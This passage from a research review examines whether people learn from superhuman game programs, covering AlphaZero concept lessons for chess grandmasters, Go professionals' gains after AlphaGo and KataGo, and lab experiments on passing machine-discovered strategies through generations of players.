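The four participants were among the highest-ranked 0.004% of internationally ranked players, and all were current or former holders of a world championship title. Each studied three or four concepts, and everyone had different ones, because the researchers wanted to try as many concepts as possible. The study had three phases:

1. The players solved four puzzles for each concept. A puzzle was a prototype position, and the solution was AlphaZero's move.
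2. They saw the same puzzles again, along with the lines that AlphaZero had calculated.
3. They solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

The players worked at home, with about two hours for the first phase, one for the second and two for the third. They wrote down their thoughts, and Schut and colleagues counted a correct move as wrong if the reasoning behind it was wrong, which makes lucky guesses less of a problem. Nobody told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to or described any of the concepts in words.

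In one puzzle, White has to decide where to put a bishop on the ninth move. The grandmaster chose the square e3, a natural move that brings out a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero puts the bishop on g5 instead, which provokes Black to attack it by pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats to e3. The detour seems pointless, because the position is the same as after the grandmaster's move except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

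That pawn becomes critical a few moves later, when AlphaZero's line gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. By the usual count, this trades 9 points for 6, and players learn early to avoid such trades. But with the pawn on h6, Black's king is vulnerable and White has the better game. If the pawn were still on h7, White would be losing.

Another puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White quietly moves the queen to d2 to prepare a pawn sacrifice near White's own king several moves later. The grandmaster missed this idea too and solved none of the concept's four puzzles in the first phase. After studying AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster solved two of four new ones.

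These are the results for all the puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, one of them only slightly. The player who improved most had solved nothing at first, so their score could not have fallen.

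The players did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, equally well on 3 and worse on 2. On average, they solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but that is too small to be consistent with their own counts. With eight rises, three ties and two falls producing a net gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error must be at least 0.32. The true average gain could then plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles. As a rougher check, if the lesson had no effect and rises and falls were equally likely, at least 8 of the 10 changes would go in the same direction about 11% of the time.

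The results are therefore encouraging but could be partly luck, especially since the puzzles varied in difficulty and were randomly assigned to before or after the lesson. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept and call for a larger one.

The players' comments are further evidence that they had met unfamiliar ideas. They described moves as "something new" and "not natural", and one called a solution a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". These comments carry weight because the players have spent their lives studying chess, often with computers. But recognizing a move as new doesn't mean understanding why it works, and another comment described the positions as "very complicated".

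### A concept or a habit

The puzzles came from positions in which even a slightly weaker AlphaZero would choose a different move, so the obvious move is probably wrong in many of them. A grandmaster who noticed this while studying the solutions could do better in the last phase without learning any concept, by distrusting natural moves and spending more time on strange ones.

Schut and colleagues accept that a reminder to look for surprising ideas may explain part of the improvement, though they do not know how much. They argue that it should affect top players less than weaker ones, because top players already look for such ideas routinely. This is reasonable, but the first phase somewhat weakens the argument. The players knew that the puzzles were difficult and had plenty of time, yet they found only a quarter of AlphaZero's moves. They may not have realised how far from normal play they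 had to look.

The study had no control group that could show whether the grandmasters had learned the specific concepts they were taught. Schut and colleagues had a suitable control for the networks, training some student networks on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and they could have used a similar one for people. Some grandmasters would study AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles about one concept, while others studied its solutions to equally surprising puzzles about other concepts. If the first group did better on new puzzles about that concept, they must have learned something specific to it. Because so few players are this strong, each grandmaster could take part in both conditions, with different concepts.

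Another way to tell whether a player has learned a concept or only a habit is to include positions where the unusual move is a mistake. A player who understood the bishop's detour would not try it when the weakened pawn made no difference, but one who had only learned to distrust natural moves might. Kim and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which a person predicts whether the machine's concept is present in each of a set of new positions. A player could pass this test without finding the right move, so it would work best alongside the puzzles.

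The players' scores also depended on agreeing with AlphaZero, which is not quite the same as playing well. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and looked at its replies to a popular opening, the Ruy Lopez. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two strongly favored a different reply. Many experts consider the two replies equally good. A network's preferences therefore depend partly on chance during training, and a grandmaster who disagrees with it is not always wrong. This matters less where the grandmaster study shows that the alternative loses an advantage, but it is a reason to check the solutions with a second strong program.

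Even if the players learned real concepts, these may have been tied to familiar arrangements of pieces. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* that Schut and colleagues used only standard chess. Lomasov's team studied a different network, which plays at grandmaster level without search but drops towards amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start. Players can't rely on memorised openings in Chess960, but ideas such as controlling the centre still apply.

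Lomasov and colleagues found vectors for six human concepts in standard positions and then tested them on 240 expert-labelled Chess960 positions. Accuracy fell for all six, including from 83.6% to 72.4% for knight outposts, which are advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away, and from 77.2% to 72.9% for control of the centre. The researchers conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of understanding the concepts. That is a strong conclusion to draw from drops of 4 to 11 percentage points. The vectors came from standard positions, so they may have fitted those positions too closely even if the network did represent the general concepts.

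Human concepts were easiest to detect in the early layers, with accuracy of up to about 85%, and harder to detect in deep layers, where it was typically 50% to 65%. This fits the difficulty McGrath and colleagues had in explaining AlphaZero's later layers, and it supports looking there for ideas that people lack. But those ideas may also be the hardest to teach. Chess960 puzzles would be a good test of whether the grandmasters can use an idea when the pieces are in unfamiliar places.

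### Examples, words and code

The grandmasters learned from examples and moves because Schut and colleagues had no reliable description to give them. Chess coaches often teach similarly, by setting a series of puzzles on one theme. The researchers also worried that describing a new idea in ordinary language would make it sound like an old one. They describe the concept behind the bishop's detour as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses while improving the placement of one's own pieces. They admit that this description may not capture the concept fully and that it isn't immediately clear what its examples have in common.

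To learn more about this concept, the researchers calculated how it related to concepts that already had names. It was connected with gaining space and recapturing pieces. These connections give a rough idea of what the concept is about, but a player could not use them to choose a move.

The method therefore teaches people without producing a rule that anyone can check. A flowchart for the spider game, by contrast, can be tested in 100,000 simulated rounds before anyone learns it. A chess concept exists only as a vector and a set of examples, so nobody can tell whether two grandmasters have learned the same thing, and neither could easily teach it to someone else. The researchers acknowledge that learning from examples alone may also be too hard for weaker players.

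They suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies. This seems promising because a player who learns only that AlphaZero prefers another move may not know what was wrong with their own. In Buçinca and colleagues' exercise experiment, people learned most from explanations that addressed the mistake they were likely to make.

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, tried to put chess ideas into words by asking language models to explain why a chess engine preferred one move to another. They gave the models positions that arose after the better move and after a worse one, and had them write a short program to distinguish the two groups. Each program represented a motif, a feature that a position either has or lacks.

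Press and Golubev then tested each motif on 24 new positions. Eight came from good continuations of the better move, and eight from the worse move. The other eight were near misses, which began with the better move but later lost the advantage. A motif's score was its lowest accuracy across the three groups. In one position, the motif "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the original examples perfectly but was also true of a near miss, so it could not be the reason for the advantage.

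When the models proposed motifs without further checks, the average score was 7.9%. Press and Golubev raised it to 23.5% with a method called BinProp. A model builds a collection of motifs, and a computer tests each one on 200,000 positions. The computer keeps a motif only if it is more common in winning positions than in losing ones and does not overlap too much with a better motif. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 29.6%, so most motifs still failed on at least one kind of new position.

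Most of the collections included ideas that every club player knows, such as having more material or keeping both bishops. One of the more unusual motifs was true when the share of legal moves that risk losing the moving piece was at least 12 percentage points higher for the opponent. A player in a timed game can't count this instantly as a computer can, so a precisely defined idea can still be too hard for people to use.

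Fifteen titled players compared BinProp's explanations with those the same models produced without it. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the preference could be due to chance. Press and Golubev did not test whether reading the explanations improved anyone's chess.

In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) measured whether written descriptions help players solve chess puzzles. They used the chess program Stockfish to work out the best moves against up to three replies at each turn, and a language model to turn this plan into prose. A player then tried to solve the puzzle using the description. At each turn, the researchers considered several replies by the opponent and continued with the one the player handled worst. This catches descriptions that work only if the opponent plays as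 expected.

Most of the players in these tests were language models. A description of the plan helped them, but they usually did better still with the plan itself, given as a list of moves and replies. Cui and colleagues conclude that putting a strategy into words is "beneficial but lossy". Naming the relevant concepts, such as a fork or the safety of the king, typically helped very little, because a name doesn't specify the next move.

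This gives some support to the decision to show the grandmasters AlphaZero's actual lines, but a language model can read a long list of variations more easily than most people can, and Cui and colleagues warn against relying on language models in place of human players. They report that their descriptions also helped people, but each description covered a single puzzle and stayed available while the player solved it, so it worked as a decision aid. To find out whether words can also teach an idea like the bishop's detour, researchers would have to take the description away and test the player on a new position.

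## What Go and chess players learned from superhuman programs

The four grandmasters studied positions that researchers had picked for them. Since 2017, professional Go players have been learning from superhuman programs without designed lessons. A program gives them its best move, each side's chance of winning and the likely continuations, and they have to work out the reasons themselves.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion. In the second game, AlphaGo made a move on the fifth line from the edge, although players had always learned to make that type of move only on the third or fourth. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver of DeepMind recalls that some players thought the person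 placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022) reports that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human choosing that move at 1 in 10,000.

Go is well suited to studying what people learn from programs because professional games are recorded in full and players may not use programs during a match. Unless players cheat, any improvement must come from what they learned beforehand. The programs are also strong enough to grade the players' moves. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) reports a rating of 5,185 for AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, while no human has been rated above 3,900. With that gap, the best human could expect to win about one game in 1,600.

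### How much the players improved

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, graded more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. For every position, the program KataGo chose its own best move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the one the player made. The quality of the player's move was

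quality = 100 − (W₁ − W₂),

where W₁ is the chance of winning, in percent, after KataGo's move, and W₂ is the chance after the player's. For example, a player who chooses a move worth 52% when the best one is worth 55% scores 97.

Move quality changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. The researchers compared players with their own earlier results, so the rise can't be due only to stronger young players replacing weaker old ones. The average gain was about 0.6 points per move, or roughly 18 points over the 30 moves each player makes in the first 60 moves of a game.

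Players also began to leave known paths earlier. In each game, Shin and colleagues looked for the first move that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game. This move normally comes later and later over the years, because the record of past games keeps growing. After the arrival of superhuman programs, it suddenly came earlier. These are the average qualities of such moves and of all other moves, relative to the other moves before AI:

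| | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

New moves improved by 1.1 points, almost twice as much as other moves. They had been clearly worse than ordinary moves and became nearly as good, which suggests that players got better at choosing when and how to experiment. But each game has only one such move, so these moves directly account for about 3% of the total improvement. Novelty could have had a larger indirect effect if unfamiliar positions made players think harder later in the game. The researchers leave open whether AI improved decisions by making players more inventive or studying with the programs caused both changes.

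### Watching a program and questioning it

Professionals seem to have learned little from AlphaGo's games alone. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) compares 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals in three periods: before AlphaGo's victory, between that victory and the release of the free program Leela Zero in October 2017, and from then until March 2020. In the middle period, players could study the moves AlphaGo had made but could not use it to analyze others. With Leela Zero, they could enter any position, try their own ideas, and see how each one changed the chance of winning and what the program would do next. Players improved after they got this kind of program.

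The researchers conclude that people learn from seeing an AI's reasoning rather than only its actions. But Leela Zero showed players a list of moves with percentages, which is not quite reasoning because it doesn't include why a move is good. Leela Zero also gave players unlimited practice and immediate feedback on their mistakes, much as the tutor for the spider game did, whereas AlphaGo had few published games. Any of these differences could explain the result. The timing is also imprecise, since an earlier free program, Leela, had come out in February 2017.

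Better evidence that the programs caused the improvement comes from players who could not use them. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a comparison by Shin and colleagues with Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the free programs. These players did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The two groups probably differed in other ways too, since the army players may have had less time to study or fewer strong opponents. Still, general changes in professional Go, such as new tournaments or better books, would not explain this difference well.

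### Who gained most

In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2023, final version 2025), Choi, Kang and colleagues looked more closely at the years around the release of Leela. They graded 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals from 2015 to 2019, taking 30 moves from each of 24,973 games. Before the release, the average move left the player's chance of winning 2.47 percentage points lower than the program's best move would have. After the release, this loss shrank by an average of 0.756 points, or about 30%, and by up to 1.3 points.

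Players improved mostly by avoiding bad mistakes. They made fewer moves that lost ten points or more, and their worst mistake in a game lost fewer points. They also chose the move the program rated highest more often. They improved most early in the game, when positions vary least between games and preparation at home is most useful.

Professionals at every level improved, but weaker ones improved more, probably in part because they had more mistakes to correct. Younger players also gained more than older ones. Choi and colleagues suggest that young people are more open to new technology and better able to use it, though the younger players may also have spent more hours with the programs. An earlier version of the paper also reported larger gains in countries where players had more exposure to AI, as one would expect if the programs caused the improvement.

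*AI, ageing and brain-work productivity* reports that the spread of AI narrowed performance gaps between professional shogi (Japanese chess) players of the same age, perhaps because studying with a program can partly make up for a lack of talent. Winning rates fell with age in several periods, but AI affected this decline only among the most talented players. Its authors think AI may have led players to retire earlier.

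Chess computers helped people long before they were superhuman. Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka studied the years from 1977 to 1989, when players in Western Europe could buy these computers but Soviet players could not. This gave them a comparison group, which most of the Go studies lack. According to a summary by Choi and colleagues, the computers helped players who had started out weaker and had few chances to train. The computers could not yet match the best humans, so they were useful mainly as opponents that were always available, and strong players surrounded by other strong players had little to gain from them.

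Soviet and Western players differed in many other ways, but it makes sense that this result differs from the one from Go. A weak computer can give practice to people who lack it, while a superhuman program can also correct the world's best professional.

### Understanding or memory

The improvement in Go might come only from memorization. Professionals could learn long sequences of the program's moves at home and play them in matches without knowing why they work. Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways.

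They first removed the moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total. The remaining moves had improved by a similar amount, so players had also become better when they chose a different move from KataGo's. However, this test would not detect players who had memorised KataGo's second choice or the first choice of a different program.

The quality of moves 21 to 50 also rose. By move 21, 99% of games differ from every earlier game, so players cannot have memorised the whole position. Quality also rose for moves made just after an opponent departed from the program's preferred line, which would have interrupted a memorised sequence.

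The researchers made similar checks on novelty. The first new move in a game still came earlier when they counted only moves that differed from KataGo's choice. To test whether players were copying new ideas from the programs, they also generated 600,000 moves of KataGo playing against itself and treated them as if they had been played before 2016. Any moves copied from those games would then no longer have counted as new, but the results hardly changed. This is a weak test because 600,000 moves make only about 10,000 openings of 60 moves, a tiny sample of what players could have seen at home.

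Together, the tests make it very unlikely that players only recited long sequences, but they are less convincing as evidence that players hadn't memorised shorter sequences for parts of the board. A player who has memorised a good sequence for one corner can use it in thousands of new positions, including after move 20 and after an opponent has done something unexpected elsewhere.

Game records could help tell the two apart, and the same kind of test would suit the chess grandmasters. Researchers could use KataGo to find positions where nearby stones make a popular new corner sequence a mistake, then check how often professionals avoid the sequence there.

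### Better corners and fewer of them

The standard corner sequences in Go, called *joseki*, changed a great deal. Players had refined them over centuries so that neither side comes out ahead. In *AI Finds A Way*, Silver describes how AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, discovered the human joseki during its 40 days of training and then abandoned some of them for new sequences it had found. Professionals now study and play these new sequences.

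In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) examined the first eight alternating moves in the first corner where the players fought, using professional games from 2003 to 2021. The sequence that became the most popular after the release of Leela had almost never occurred before, but its share soon reached 18.7%. The new favourites were also better balanced by the program's estimates. Players expect a joseki, or standard corner sequence, to give both sides an even result, so the change was an improvement by their own standard.

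At the same time, players came to rely on far fewer sequences. The four most common had made up between 8% and 13% of the total for about 15 years. Their share rose to 37%. The researchers also used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market:

H = Σ sᵢ²,

where sᵢ is the share of sequence i. H is the probability that two corners chosen at random have the same sequence. It rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is like going from 200 equally popular sequences to 20.

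Players spent less time than before on these opening sequences and more on the later parts of the game, where preparation helps less. This suggests that much of their corner play was from memory. They may still have understood the moves, since an expert who has worked out why a sequence is good will also play it quickly.

The best players changed their play the most. By 2021, the ten leading sequences made up 66.8% of those started by players in the top tenth of the rankings, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that top players learn more from a program because they can work out the reasons for its unexplained moves. This is plausible, but top players may also study more or have better memories. In the same researchers' other study, weaker professionals improved the most, so adopting a program's usual sequences is not a good measure of how much a player has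 gained from it.

The loss of diversity doesn't necessarily contradict Shin and colleagues' finding that players became more inventive, because the two studies measure different things. Shin and colleagues counted a move as new if the sequence on the whole board was new, and players can produce many new games by combining a few familiar corner sequences. With 20 possible sequences in each of the four corners, there are 20⁴, or 160,000, combinations, before counting the order in which the players start them.

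### Four centuries of openings

A longer view makes AI look less important. Beheim analysed 118,348 games between humans, played from 1600 to 2024, and concentrated on the first two moves. Only 256 different pairs of opening moves occur in all these games, once mirror images and rotations count as the same, and eight of them cover 90% of the games. To measure diversity, Beheim calculated

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

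where pᵢ is the share of opening i. If all openings are equally common, D is simply their number, and it is lower if a few dominate.

Go openings were most diverse in the early twentieth century, when young Japanese professionals tried many new ones. Most of these disappeared after the Second World War. Diversity recovered in the 1970s and 1980s and then declined again, reaching its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo's victory. It rose moderately when superhuman programs arrived. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but within a few years the pace had returned to its earlier level, and no new families of openings had appeared.

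AI therefore can't have caused the long decline in this kind of diversity. Beheim points to the internet, which connected players around the world from the early 1990s, and to how players formed communities. He identified these communities from records of who played whom, and found that diversity was greatest when there were many small ones and fell as they gave way to a few large ones. An unusual opening can survive in a small, separate group long enough for someone to improve it, whereas players in a large, connected group all quickly hear which opening is best. This pattern is a correlation across a few historical periods, which also differed in wars, politics and the rules of the game.

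Beheim's conclusion that AI had a modest effect is right for the first two moves, but those are a coarse measure. Two players can make the same first two moves as their teachers and still play a completely different sequence in the first corner, where Choi and colleagues found the large change. These corner sequences had been stable for about 15 years before 2017, through much of the internet era, so a slow trend that began earlier would not explain the sudden change.

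People had also already found many of the moves that superhuman programs play. Brinkmann and colleagues cite an analysis of 300 years of games, in which human players' moves matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero more and more often over time. The match rate rose steeply from 2017, but it had been growing long before anyone could copy the program. Part of today's similarity between human and machine play must therefore come from people finding the same good moves on their own.

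Beheim notes that human chess skill rose after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, especially among young players, but that later programs such as Stockfish and AlphaZero caused no clear disruption. The changes in Go may likewise turn out to be a single adjustment rather than the start of continuous discovery.

Professionals who want to win should use the best sequences available, but spectators may find games with fewer openings dull. If all players learn from similar programs, they may also share the same mistakes. Strong Go programs can badly misjudge certain arrangements of stones, and few of these players would have the experience to notice.

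### More of the board unresolved

Most of these measures concern openings or the quality of single moves. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) tried to measure an aspect of playing style over most of the game. They call it tension, meaning how much of the board the players leave undecided at once.

To measure it, they had KataGo predict who would end up owning each point on the board. They divided the board into groups of connected stones and empty areas that either player might still win. Then they added a stone at a random place and had KataGo predict again. If the predictions for two areas both changed, their fates were probably related. They repeated this with several random stones. They then linked groups to one another and to the empty areas, but not empty areas directly to each other. A link was stronger if the predictions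 at both ends changed more and if the two ends were closer together. Its strength also depended on the size of an empty area and on how much free space a group had around it.

Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links. It is high when many groups and areas depend strongly on one another. Suppose there are four groups of stones and every link has strength 1. If the groups form two separate pairs, the tension is 1, and a player can deal with each pair on its own. If all four groups are linked to one another, the tension is 3, and a move near any of them affects the rest.

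The researchers calculated the average tension over the first 200 moves of professional games from 1980 to 2026, using about 150 games for every four years. Tension was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise around 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above its earlier level. Since 2016, it has been close to the tension in games Leela Zero plays against itself.

The early start makes the rise harder to attribute to AI. Cerioli and colleagues point out that the start coincided with a new generation of Go programs, such as Crazy Stone, but those programs were much weaker than top professionals, who had little reason to imitate them. The growth of online play and the merging of national playing communities are at least as likely to explain the first part of the rise. AlphaGo and its successors are a more plausible cause of the peak after 2016.

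General improvement is a poor explanation for the rise in tension among professionals, because tension falls as players get better. Beginners have the highest tension, higher even than a program that plays at random, because they start fights everywhere and leave many weak groups behind. Tension then declines steadily up to the strongest amateurs.

Professional Go players didn't copy where the programs put their stones. In tournaments between different programs, they tend to play farther from the previous stone, closer to the edge and less often next to enemy stones than humans do. Since 2016, professionals have shifted slightly in the opposite direction on all three. When Cerioli and colleagues generated artificial games with the programs' placement habits but no planning, those games had low tension. The high tension in the programs' real games must therefore come from how their moves work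 together, so copying their placement alone would not have reproduced it.

This is some evidence that players learned more than memorised corner sequences, since no fixed sequence covers a whole-board fight in the middle of a game. But the study doesn't quite show that AI taught people to handle complexity, as its title says. In games that were still close, recent professionals made a serious mistake on 4.4% of their moves, compared with 2.1% for the programs. The professionals' rate was close to zero in the first 40 moves, rose to between 5% and 10% in the middle of the game, and approached 15% near the end. The researchers did not compare these rates with those of earlier professionals in equally complicated positions, so players may have learned to handle such positions better, or may only have become more willing to enter them.

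### Game records and experiments

Go gives the best evidence so far that people can keep using what they learn from a superhuman machine. In the studies of tutors for planning games, people trained for less than an hour and were tested at most a day or so later. Go professionals improved over several years, in games that decided their income and against opponents who would exploit a badly understood idea. They improved without anyone turning the programs' strategies into rules or lessons. Experts with enough time and motivation may need only a program that can analyze any position they ask about.

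Other people may not benefit in the same way. Professionals already know what to look for and can spend all day on one game. Go also has a clear winner and a program that can grade every decision, unlike most everyday choices. Because the programs have remained available, the records can't show how long players would keep their new skill without them.

The records show when a program came out but usually not who used it, for how long or what they studied, which an experiment would record. Many other things also changed in the same years. For example, matches moved online during the pandemic, which made cheating easier. Shin, Kim and Kim used their measure to detect a case of cheating in a professional match. Cheating can't explain an improvement that began in 2017, but it could inflate the results for 2020 and 2021.

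In the experiments with flowcharts and tutors, researchers randomly assigned people to get help or not and knew exactly which strategy they were teaching, so they could check whether people used it. A similar experiment with Go players would answer many of the questions that game records can't. One group could study with a program that showed only its best move, another with a program that also showed win percentages and continuations, and a third could spend the same amount of time studying human games. All three groups would then play from positions where the program's usual corner sequence is sometimes right and sometimes a mistake.

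## Whether a machine's strategy survives after the machine is gone

Go professionals still have their programs, and the spider-game tutor's pupils all learned their rule from the program, so neither case shows that a strategy can survive without the machine. For a strategy to be preserved, people have to pass it on to others who never saw the machine, who then pass it on again.

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, propose three conditions for a machine's strategy to have this kind of lasting effect:

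- People rarely find the strategy by themselves.
- People can learn it and pass it on.
- People can see that it works better than what they already do.

If people can easily find a strategy on their own, the machine adds little. If they can't learn the strategy, they still need the machine, and if they can't see the strategy's advantage, they have no reason to copy it.

### A gain that faded

*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes an earlier experiment by the same Berlin group, in which a machine's influence soon disappeared. Its 177 participants planned routes of eight moves through small networks, where each move won or lost points. They played in 1,600 chains of eight players, each of whom watched the previous player's route and then had 15 seconds to enter their own. In half the chains, an algorithm took the second player's place. It readily accepted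 large early losses, which people tend to avoid.

In networks where avoiding large losses was a mistake, the player right after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than players in the human-only chains. The next player scored about 13 points more, a difference that was not statistically significant, and later players gained nothing. People also copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm than from a human with the same score, although nobody told them which was which. They seem to have disliked the large losses in its routes.

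The design made it hard for the strategy to survive. The researchers had tuned the algorithm to perform about as well as people, so its strategy had no great advantage for players to notice. Each player also saw only one predecessor, so a single failure could stop the strategy from being passed on. If each learner picks up a strategy with probability λ, the chance that it survives n learners in a row is λⁿ. With λ = ½, this is less than 2% after six people.

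Groups can do much better if learners choose whom to copy. In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2022), 3,450 people put six images into a hidden order by comparing two at a time, and earned more if they needed fewer comparisons. One method always uses the same 15 comparisons. A better one can take as few as five, but it is harder to learn because the next comparison depends on the results of earlier ones.

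In an experiment with only human players, 20 of the 150 people who started the populations found the better method by themselves. In ten populations, later players saw other people's scores and chose whom to learn from, and after 12 generations the better method dominated eight of them. Ten other populations began with the same people's solutions, but later players couldn't see the scores, and the easier method dominated nine of them.

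A short calculation shows why choice matters so much. Suppose that a share x of a large generation uses a strategy, and that each learner sees five of its members and copies the best. The share in the next generation is then

x′ = λ(1 − (1 − x)⁵),

where the part in brackets is the chance that at least one of the five uses the strategy. If λ is ½ and a quarter of people use the strategy, the share rises to 38% in the next generation and settles at about 48%. If learners choose at random instead, x′ = λx, and the share halves every time. With choice, even a strategy that is hard to learn can last, as long as λ is above 20%. In the sorting experiment, about 35% of the people who learned from a high performer became high performers themselves.

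*AI-Driven Cultural Evolution*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, mentions both the sorting result and the Berlin group's own short-lived effect. For the new experiment, the group replaced its chains with populations in which learners could choose whom to copy.

### Three losses before the gains

In Brinkmann and colleagues' experiment, participants made ten moves through a network of 12 places. Each move changed their score by −50, 0, 100, 200 or 400 points, and they could see only the moves available from their current place. To reach the moves worth 400 points, they first had to make three moves that each lost 50.

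A player who avoids all losses can earn at most 10 × 200 = 2,000 points. A player who takes the three losses first can earn up to 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650. But after three moves, the player who took the losses has −150 points and the other may have 600. The player who took the losses takes the lead only on the seventh move, with 1,450 points against 1,400.

The strategy was hard to find mainly because people avoided the losing moves that lead to it. They took no losses in 58% of their practice rounds, whereas random moves would have avoided losses in less than 2%. Random moves would have reached the area with the 400-point moves in 30% of rounds, but people reached it in only 6%. People who practised for six rounds avoided losses more as the rounds went on.

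The machines were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. They too began by avoiding losses, but found the better strategy during 20,000 practice rounds. Those rounds took about five minutes, roughly the time people needed to play six.

### Passing the strategy on

The researchers put 1,155 people into 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines. The other 15 had only human players.

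From the second generation on, each person practised alone on two networks and then saw the average scores of five players, drawn at random from the previous generation. They chose one to learn from, knowing that it might be a machine but not which ones were. They then did the following on each of four networks:

1. They watched the chosen player's moves.
2. They repeated those moves, gaining 100 points for each correct move and losing 100 for each wrong one.
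3. They tried the network themselves and compared their result with the chosen player's.

Finally, they played four new networks alone, and the next generation could learn from those games. Their bonus depended on both their own score in these games and how well their learners did. Nobody played the same network in two rounds, so memorising a route was no use.

Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered the best strategy, in the fourth generation, and four others then learned it. In all 15 populations that began with machines, at least one person used the strategy in the next generation. Nine of these populations kept it in every generation, and six had lost it by the end.

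One person was enough for a population to count as keeping the strategy, because the researchers looked at whether its best player averaged more than 2,000 points. The average scores give a better idea of how widely people used it:

| Generation | Populations that began with machines | Human-only populations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 1,887 | 1,482 | 405 |
| Fifth | 1,815 | 1,586 | 229 |

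The difference was still statistically significant in the last generation, but it had shrunk by more than 40%. Scores fell slightly in the populations that began with machines and rose in the others, partly because one of the others found the strategy on its own. Five generations are too few to tell whether the gap would have kept shrinking or levelled off. With only 15 populations, the true rate of preservation could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to five-sixths.

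When people could see the scores, 86.7% picked the best of the five players on offer. In the second generation, 90% of learners picked a machine. By the last generation, every player had learned from a machine indirectly, through earlier players. This was also true in the six populations that had lost the strategy, so a link to a machine does not show that a player learned its strategy.

People's written accounts are better evidence of what they learned. The researchers asked them to describe their approach before and after they learned from another player, and did not show these notes to other participants. In the populations that began with machines, only 2.7% of later players' notes mentioned accepting losses before they watched another player, compared with 39.8% afterwards. The share afterwards ranged from about 30% to 50% across generations and tended to fall. One person advised others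 to "take a loss for the first three moves". In the human-only populations, the share was 1.9%.

### Making the strategy harder to find or learn

Small populations can lose even a good strategy by chance. Suppose that only one of eight players uses it. Each learner then has a five in eight chance of seeing that player's score. If 45% of those who see it learn the strategy, roughly the rate in the last pilot study, there is about a 7% chance that nobody in the next generation will use it. That risk returns whenever the number of users falls to one. Brinkmann and colleagues expect larger populations to protect strategies better, because more people can demonstrate them.

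They also ran a computer simulation with 20 generations of 20 simulated players, or agents. Five machines joined the first generation, and every agent could use either a cautious strategy or a better one. An agent that tries the better strategy k times discovers it with probability

D = 1 − (1 − d)ᵏ,

where d is the chance of success on each try. The agents that stood for humans had ten tries each and spent only 1% of them on the better strategy. The researchers gave the machines up to 100,000 tries and, in some runs, had them divide these equally between the two strategies.

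Suppose d is one in a thousand. The human agents then have about a 4% chance of finding the better strategy across all 20 generations. Five machines with 1,000 tries each have about a 5% chance if they share the human bias, but a 92% chance if they divide their tries equally. Machines can therefore help by trying more often and by trying what people avoid.

When the researchers made the strategy hard to learn from others, it failed to spread even if the machines had found it. It also tended to disappear when agents were bad at picking the best performer or when luck had a large effect on scores. Picking the best performer mattered less when machines were present in every generation, because agents could relearn a lost strategy from them.

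The simulation makes the argument precise, but it is not independent evidence about people. Its agents always use the better strategy once they have learned it, and that strategy yields twice the reward of the cautious one. Participants in the earlier chain experiment, however, were less willing to copy a good solution that involved large losses.

### A task built to meet the conditions

Brinkmann and colleagues adjusted their task through ten rounds of pilot studies until it met the conditions. In the first version, people could see the whole network, but they failed to repeat the best strategy even after watching it. In a simpler version, most people learned the strategy, but some also found it without help. The researchers counted this as a failure and hid the parts of the network that players had not reached. In the final version, nobody in the first generation found the strategy, and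 people could follow it by taking a loss whenever one was available.

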